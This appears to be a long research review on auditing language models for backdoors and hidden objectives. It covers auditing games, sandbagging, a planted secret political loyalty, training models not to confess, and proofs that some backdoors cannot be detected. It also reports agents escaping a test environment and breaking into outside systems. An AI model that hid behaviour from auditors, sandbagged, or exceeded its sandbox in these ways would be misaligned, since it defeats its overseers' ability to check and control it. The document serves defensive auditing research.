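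Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers, as an outsider does with a closed model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast its failure with the success of a team that had the weights and the training data.

The prompts-only team's failure is only weak evidence for openness. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the prompts-only team. When a team with both the weights and the data succeeds, its success doesn't show which of them mattered. The goal also wasn't quite a backdoor, because it didn't depend on a single trigger.

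Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that played it many times. They could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and many agents got stuck on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

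Repeated play also let Anthropic measure what each tool contributed. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning rather than exact wording, were both key to winning. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) similarly report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could recover the goal in the original game, while asking the model directly never worked.

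Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so they may succeed less often on other models. The data search may also have been easier than a search for a real backdoor, because Marks and colleagues had used training documents that described the behaviour. Somebody planting a backdoor has no reason to describe it in the training data.

### Adding one kind of access at a time

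*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* measures how much the training data helps an auditor who doesn't have the weights. The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using an attack on eight of them and harmless data on the other five. One attack trained the model to write insecure code when it saw a trigger. Others taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a secret cipher, or hid a few harmful examples among clean ones. An AI agent then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time.

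The table shows how many of the attacks the agent caught at a false positive rate of 1%. It also gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| A standard test with 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Training data and prompts | 20.3% | 0.79 |
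| Training data, prompts and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.81 |

With prompts alone, the agent did little better than chance. It needed the training data to work out what to ask. In one audit, it read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and asked in that cipher how to make a bomb. The base model could not interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

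The exact percentages are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of clean models for each set of tools, so a single false alarm makes a false positive rate of 1%. One combination of tools caught 4.2% of attacks at that rate but 59.5% at a rate of 5%. The AUC doesn't depend on one threshold, and it was slightly higher for the data alone than for the full set of tools. Both columns show the large gap between prompts and data.

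Repeating the audit helped as much as adding tools. An agent that reviewed ten audits, all done with only data and prompts, caught 49.4% of the attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access.

These datasets were small enough for a language model to summarise in full, and the summaries exposed an attack in which 1% of the examples were harmful. If a pretraining set of a billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the harmful share would be 40,000 times smaller. The agent did worst on number lists generated by a misaligned teacher model, where no single example looks wrong.

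### Weights without the training data

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors the opposite kind of access. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by failing a test on purpose. The team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This works like a backdoor in reverse, because the password restores normal performance instead of triggering bad behavior.

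Two of the five models the auditors examined were sandbagging. The opposing team had given the other three odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors could inspect activations but didn't know how the models were trained. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and using probes, they classified only one model correctly. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

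The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A developer could therefore use this method to remove sandbagging without being able to tell which models had been doing it.

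Marks and colleagues gave their teams only one model, and it had a hidden objective, so no team could lose by flagging a model without one. That may explain much of the difference between the two games' results. No team in the sandbagging game had the training data, so the results don't show how much the data would have helped. But the training examples presumably contained the password, which the auditors had no other way to look up.

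AuditBench tested tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They combined each behaviour with two ways of training it in and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

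| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

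The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the agent often failed to use good tools. The agent never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

Only the last tool in the table needs the weights, and it made the agent perform worse. The "honest" model often reported faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Across five tools that use activations, the success rate averaged 46.9% on the easiest group of models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the hardest group, they lowered the success rate by 3.8 percentage points.

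An auditor of a closed model can still be at a disadvantage, because the three best tools require control over the raw text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. Anyone with the weights has this control, but a user of a closed model has it only if the company's interface allows it, which an ordinary chat window doesn't.

The best tools also work partly by making the model reveal its training data. In one behaviour, which resembles a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no tool that used activations helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor with the fine-tuning data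 could have read about such users directly. AuditBench has no tool that searches the data, so nobody has measured how much better that auditor would do.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each extra level of access helps with a different task, detecting when a language model is lying. They trained probes on 100 to 3,000 labelled answers. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 answers and no activations, 0.92 with 100 answers and activations from the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 answers and those activations. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. A company might therefore be able to give auditors most of what they need to detect lying without handing over all its weights.

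The benefit of extra access depended on knowing what kind of lie to look for. On kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and in some cases extra access made the results worse. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has the same problem, because they have no examples of it to train a probe on.

### How training changes the difficulty

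Success in AuditBench depended as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model as on the auditor's tools. They planted the behaviour in half of the models with 40,000 invented documents that described it, and in the other half with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, either with good examples to imitate or with both examples and a penalty for confessing.

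Models that had learned from documents and then imitated good examples were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. Models that had learned from conversations and then received penalties for confessing were the hardest, at 22.2%. On these, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall, text continuation with a helper, was most successful on models that had learned from documents, which makes sense because they had trained on plain text.

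In July 2026, *The model organism lottery* (a "model organism" is a test model) examined this problem. The researchers built 54 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The results of four interpretability methods still varied widely with the way a quirk had been trained in, and which ways made it harder to find changed from one quirk to the next.

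Most test models learn their hidden behaviour in a separate round of fine-tuning after the developer has finished training them. The researchers also mixed the examples that teach this behaviour into the developer's own fine-tuning data, where they made up less than 2.5%. Two of the four methods, including one that uses another model to describe the activations in words, scored lowest or second lowest on these models for every hidden behaviour. An attacker who poisons a developer's data would produce a model more like these, so the usual tests may make white-box tools look better than they are. The researchers could run this experiment because OLMo 2's fine-tuning data is public.

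White-box tools can help an auditor find one hidden behaviour and hinder the search for another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an AI auditor models with a planted bias in their medical reasoning. All three white-box methods improved on black-box access when the bias concerned race, but changing the activations lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 when it concerned age. The auditor did much better with black-box tools on models that tended to state their bias.

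Existing test models may also not behave like models a real attacker would release. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* lists AuditBench's models among those that behave unrealistically. This unrealistic behaviour could make the models easier to catch, but it could also distract an auditor from the planted behaviour.

### A loyalty that auditors could not find by asking

In a study published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested a backdoor closer to the kind that people worry about. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise they behaved normally, even when a user had similar views that favoured somebody else. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition.

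They then tested what auditors could discover at five levels of prior knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what kind of conversation sets off the loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the politician, but not the kind of conversation.
5. The auditor knows both.

The black-box audit used five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer, with 30 responses per technique from each model. At the first three levels, none of the responses revealed the loyalty. Knowing which conversations to try did not help an auditor who didn't know the politician. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of responses from the three main models, and most other techniques did worse. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to distinguish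 loyal models from ordinary ones at the first three levels.

An auditor could try every politician in turn, but with 500 politicians, 20 kinds of conversation and 20 attempts at each combination, this would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare the results carefully with those from an ordinary model, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal in response to extreme prompts.

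Someone with the training data could skip this search, because the poisoned conversations identify the politician. Lamerton and Roger had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random samples from each of several datasets and rate how concerning each sample was from 1 to 5. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for the share of top-rated samples that were poisoned.

| Poison in the dataset | Samples with the top rating | Of these, poisoned | Plausible range |
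|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 6–79% |

The counts are so small that the ranges overlap almost completely, so the apparent decline could be chance. Some decline is expected, though, because there is less poison to find. The monitor did far better than random selection in all three datasets, but it probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned samples it read.

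Lamerton and Roger write that one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning set where one example in 32 is poisoned, but this share is about 20,000 times higher than in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. In a pretraining set, a random sample of 100 documents would almost never contain any poison, so the monitor would have to check the whole set, and false positives would again be a problem.

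However, 250 documents may not be enough to plant a loyalty like this one. Under the same training conditions, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after the model had seen fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. If complicated behaviours generally need more poisoned data, then the backdoors that are hardest to find by questioning a model may be easier to find in its training data. A single experiment can't establish that, and an attacker might need fewer examples if they were better.

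The data would also help an auditor confirm a suspicion. Even when the auditor knew the politician and the condition, the five black-box techniques revealed the loyalty in only 18% of responses from the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 4 to 8% when the auditor named a different politician. Conversations built like the training examples triggered the loyalty about 70% of the time, so an auditor who found one poisoned conversation could try it on the model. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this, and they left white-box methods to later work.

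### Who can see inside a closed model?

The company that built a closed model still has access to it. Anthropic's staff, for example, audited Claude Opus 4 before its release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of Anthropic's methods, in which a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so they were much easier to catch than a model with a backdoor.

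*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside auditors under contract often have only black-box access, limited information that they can't verify, and days instead of weeks to do the work. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest lets auditors prompt the model and gives them minimal information. The highest includes activations, gradients, permission to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information, which can include details of the training data.

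A company can also restrict an investigation after something has gone wrong. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

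Incidents like this have increased the pressure for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but don't answer to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees, because testing the final version of a model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

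| | Public release of data and weights | Outside auditors under contract | The developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | Anyone with the skills and computing power | Few | Whoever the company assigns |
| Independence | The developer can't choose the reviewers or edit their findings | The developer may limit the questions and edit the report | The developer employs the reviewers |
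| Depth | Everything published, but no internal records | Anything from prompts to nearly full access | Potentially everything |
| Time | No deadline, but usually after release | Often only days | Depends on the release schedule |

The number of reviewers matters. Combining many audits raised the success rate from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's experiment, and from 5.6% to 49.4% in the one with OpenAI's fine-tuned models. But every agent in both experiments did a full audit, whereas publishing a model only gives people the opportunity to do one. The xz backdoor went unnoticed in software that anyone could inspect.

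Private auditors have the advantage of examining a model before release, when the company can still withhold it if they find a backdoor. They may also see internal records that even fully open developers don't publish.

Auditors' private access to the data can replace public release if the company is honest, but it offers much less protection if the company planted the backdoor. If an outsider poisoned web pages or an employee tampered with the data, the company wants to find the backdoor and can give its auditors everything. A dishonest developer can hide the evidence from its staff and show a contracted auditor a clean dataset that it didn't use. The auditor would then need proof that the dataset produced the weights, just as the public would.

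### A hidden condition in a released model

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire used public training data to trace a conditional behaviour in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the model refused certain harmful requests but complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Nobody had planted this behaviour, but the instruction acted much like a trigger.

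Ai2, OLMo's developer, publishes intermediate versions of the weights, so Goodfire could see when the behaviour appeared. It emerged during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Goodfire then looked for the pairs that had caused it. If h is the average activation over an answer, the method computes two directions,

> b = average of [h(answer after preference training) − h(answer before)]
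>
> v = h(preferred answer in a training pair) − h(rejected answer)

and ranks each pair by the cosine of the angle between b and v. A cosine near 1 means that the pair pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. To compute b, Goodfire used 150 harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. When Goodfire removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the training, harmful answers fell by 63%. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Twenty language models had written the dataset's answers, and leaving out the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500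 for one using a language model as a judge.

An outsider could have discovered this behaviour in a closed model by trying the right prompts, but couldn't have traced it to the training pairs or tested the explanation by retraining. However, Goodfire started with a known behaviour. It also grouped training pairs and test prompts without knowing what to look for, which revealed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, but it doesn't claim that this would have found the formatting condition. The behaviour also came from thousands of training pairs, which leave far more evidence than a few hundred poisoned documents would.

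*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead started with the weights and then checked the data. The researchers found unusual topics in the changes that fine-tuning had made to an OLMo model, including Midjourney, an image generator. In a sample of 3,000 examples from the public fine-tuning data, about 0.1%, or only about three examples, concerned Midjourney. This confirmed that they had found a rare topic from the weights. Political content was more than ten times as common in the data but did not show up in the weights, so failing to find a topic in the weights is weak evidence that it was absent from the data.

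Both cases concern training data that the developer published in good faith. Among the released models discussed here, Apertus comes closest to having a planted backdoor. Its public data contains poisoned conversations, but the model didn't respond reliably to their trigger. If no malicious backdoor were ever found in a released language model, that would be weak evidence that none exist. Even with AuditBench's best tool, the agent failed in 42% of investigations, although it knew that every model had a hidden behavior. Finding none would also be weak evidence against openness, because a developer that intends to plant a backdoor has good reason not to publish the data that would reveal it.

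## Are some backdoors provably impossible to detect?

No practical tool can detect some backdoors unless mathematical assumptions behind modern cryptography are false. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for auditors who can only query a model and, with some simple networks, for auditors who have all the weights.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The trigger is a small change that works on almost any input, rather than a fixed phrase, and only someone with a secret key can work out what to change.

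### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a clean model, and the attacker's procedure produces a backdoored model together with the secret key. An auditor's test A looks at one model and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

> advantage = | Pr(A flags a backdoored model) − Pr(A flags a clean model) |

A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate. It is 0 for a test that flags models at random and 1 for a perfect test. Microsoft's scanner flagged 88% of the models with one kind of backdoor and no clean models, so its advantage was 0.88.

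A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. The exact meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a number n that sets how hard the underlying cryptographic problem is, much like the length of a key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. For example, an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and is about 10⁻³⁰ when n is 100.

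A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even when given the complete model, including every weight. Both definitions include tests that nobody has invented yet. The proofs therefore show that any successful test could be turned into a program that solves a problem cryptographers believe is intractable.

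### The idea of the proofs

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof works for any kind of model and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

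Someone auditing a closed model could not find such a backdoor by prompting it, however cleverly. Seeing the backdoor in use wouldn't help either, since each new trigger needs its own signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in the weights, so an auditor with the weights might notice the check and conclude that the model had a backdoor, even without being able to trigger it.

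For white-box auditors, the main proof concerns random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training simple classifiers. The network has one hidden layer. The weights g₁ to gₘ that lead into it and the offsets b₁ to bₘ are random numbers that training never changes. Training only sets the output weights w₁ to wₘ. For an input x, the model's yes-or-no answer is the sign of

> w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

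The attacker draws the g's so that they look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses each cosine's sign and therefore the model's answer.

The attacker tampers only with the choice of random numbers and then trains the model in the usual way, and the proof depends on this. Anyone with a test that recognised these backdoored models could take any list of numbers, train a model with it in the same way, and run the test to find out whether the list contained the pattern. Telling such lists from truly random ones is a problem known as continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the encryption now being introduced to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard.

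Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and are used in many real networks. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) showed that ordinary scientific software is enough to build the Fourier version. The models were tiny, with 64 to 128 numbers as input. In the main test, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the secret key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, compared with 48.9% for a random key. With a different setting, the secret key reversed over 99%.

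Six statistical checks showed no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. But they also showed none between two clean models with different random numbers, so it is unclear how large a difference they could have detected. The proof guarantees security only as the problem grows, and Collins and colleagues did not establish that the problem is hard at these sizes. They also point out that an attacker who adds the same key to many inputs might leave a pattern in the system's logs. Anyone who saw one input both with and without the key could subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

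### When the attacker controls only the randomness

The Fourier result matters for open training data mainly because the client can prescribe the training data and the algorithm, and the attacker follows both exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. The proof holds even if the auditor sees those numbers along with the data and the finished weights.

Searching the dataset would find nothing, because it contains no poisoned examples. Replaying the training from the published random numbers would reproduce the weights exactly, so it wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues add that outlier filters such as spectral signatures would also fail unless they solved the lattice problem.

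Taking the choice of random numbers away from the developer would work. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The client can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. A public seed would also work if it were drawn after the developer had committed to its data and code, and if a fixed generator turned it into all the random numbers used in training.

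The developer could not get around this by trying many seeds. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, a row of ordinary random numbers had about a 20% chance of fitting a given secret pattern, and the model had 1,200 rows. The probability that all of them would fit by luck is about 10⁻⁸⁴⁴, so a few billion attempts would not help. The generator has to be trustworthy, though. Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator standardised by the US government, turned out to have a backdoor.

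For these simple networks, anyone with the training data can even more easily draw new random numbers and retrain the output weights. This removes any backdoor without anyone having to detect it first. Doing the same for a large language model would mean paying for the whole training run again.

Verified randomness solves only part of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues note that it suits a client who has decided exactly how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers. A developer who also designs the model and the training method, as the makers of language models do, can hide a backdoor elsewhere. Verified randomness also doesn't protect against poisoned documents.

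### How far the proofs are from language models

The random weights in the Fourier networks stay fixed, whereas a language model's weights start out random but change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. They proved that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same answers and is unchanged by further gradient training. A signature backdoor could therefore survive fine-tuning, but the attacker would have to construct the network directly, and an auditor with the weights might notice this.

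*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, as long as the developer scrambles the finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

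Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known forms of this obfuscation are far too slow for real models. The proof also compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has been obfuscated in the same way. A fully open developer would have little reason to obfuscate its weights, so obfuscation alone would be suspicious.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) drops the assumption that the auditor has limited computing power. Even an auditor who could carry out any calculation would have only a small advantage in detecting its backdoor. This backdoor has the opposite effect to the one in the loan example. Someone with the key can make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same, which could make a system treat two different things as a match.

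The first layer of their network uses a random matrix to compress an input of n numbers into m numbers. Backdoored training differs from honest training only in how it draws this matrix. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the greatest advantage that any test can have is proportional to

> √(m/n)

This is small for large networks but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a test that achieves it, in which the auditor adds up the squares of all the entries in the matrix. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the total averages one million for a clean matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. But the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the auditor would be right only about 51% of the time.

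The theorem requires that the first layer stay random throughout training, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. Text satisfies the last condition, but language models normally break the first because their first layer is trained. An ordinary image classifier breaks the condition on later layers, because its final layer compresses many numbers into a few labels. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore used a different kind of model for their demonstration on small pictures of clothing. In that demonstration, n was 784 and m was 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little about how well the backdoor was hidden.

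In their theory, nearly every honestly drawn matrix of this kind already has secret keys that would work, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker gets one by choosing the key first and then drawing the matrix to fit. If the matrix came from a public seed, the keys would still exist, but the developer would have no better chance of finding one than anybody else.

They also report a weakness in the 2022 result. For random Fourier features, people without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives the attacker no advantage over them.

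*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a white-box proof of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original, so anyone who had the original weights could still see that they had been changed.

### If the attacker can only poison the data

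An attacker who posts poisoned pages on the web controls neither the random numbers nor the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) showed in October that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned data to plant a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to use but computationally infeasible for a well-informed defender to learn.

Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so that V(x) is 1 for a trigger and 0 for anything else. The attacker prepares a set S of m examples. Each trigger has the payload as its answer, and each of the other inputs has a normal answer. If the backdoor works, a model trained on S produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. But this makes it a classifier for V:

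> h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 if it does not

If the backdoor fails on at most 5% of triggers and activates on at most 5% of other inputs, then h is wrong at most 5% of the time. Planting the backdoor was therefore a way of learning V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same training and learn V about as well.

An attacker can use poisoning to plant a rule that is easy to learn, but the defender can learn it too. If the rule is as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, neither the defender nor the model can learn it from the poisoned data, so the backdoor doesn't work. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read it if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, the model can only have learned it from the labels.

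Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret multiplier for its position, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers each. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

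| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret multipliers for all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised much of the data without learning the rule behind it.

The results were similar for three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy averaged between 79 and 90%, and the defender's between 80 and 88%. Triggers like these can be learned from examples without much difficulty, even though they are hard to find with a text search.

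However, the defender needs those examples, which must come from the same distribution as the attacker's and include enough triggers. A defender who has hundreds of working triggers already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko says that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule. It does not cover detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. Knowing the rule is still valuable, because it lets the defender block triggers that nobody has used yet.

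Anyone who can run the model and recognise the payload can easily get labels, but finding triggers is hard. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used an existing trigger-search tool, Piccolo, to generate candidates. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information, and with three to eight, about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had to be given the payload in advance.

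Published training data could make this condition easier to meet. If the attacker's examples are in the dataset, the defender has all of them, which is the number the theorem requires, but doesn't know which ones they are. A text search could identify most of them if the payload is a recognisable phrase. Otherwise, the defender has to find 250 documents among a billion.

The theorem also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used. It therefore doesn't cover poisoning in which the attacker optimises the inputs themselves, as Bouaziz and colleagues did when they planted a secret prompt that appeared nowhere in the training data.

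### Checking each input for a trigger

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, it might be possible to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
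3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, so this is a white-box game. Without a limit on computing time, the defender's best guaranteed success rate is

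> max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, d·ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it changes one answer in a thousand, d·ε is 1 and the formula may guarantee no more than a coin toss.

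The defender wins by taking many small random samples of inputs, labeling them with the suspect function, and learning a new function from each sample. Most samples contain no input that the backdoor affects, so most of the new functions predict the clean function's output. If the majority prediction for the input being tested differs from the suspect function's output, that input is probably a trigger.

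In general this takes far too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce circuits like those in their proof, though a trained network might well be obscure in a looser sense.

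In one of their examples, the defender examines how a function reached its answer and doesn't need to relearn the function, which resembles what interpretability researchers hope to do. The function is a decision tree, which answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a final node. When inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender only has to check how many questions were answered before the input reached its final node. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an unusually long path, in either the clean tree or the backdoored one, and long paths are rare in the clean tree.

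The game favours the defender in one way, because the trigger is drawn at random, while a real attacker can choose it. Christiano and colleagues needed the random draw because otherwise the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and defence would be impossible. The game also puts the defender at a disadvantage, since the defender learns nothing about how the function was made. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and dataset might be enough to find a trigger despite obfuscation, but they propose this as a topic for further research and have no theorem about training data. In their proof, a defender who knew one secret number that the attacker used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

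### Removing a backdoor without finding it

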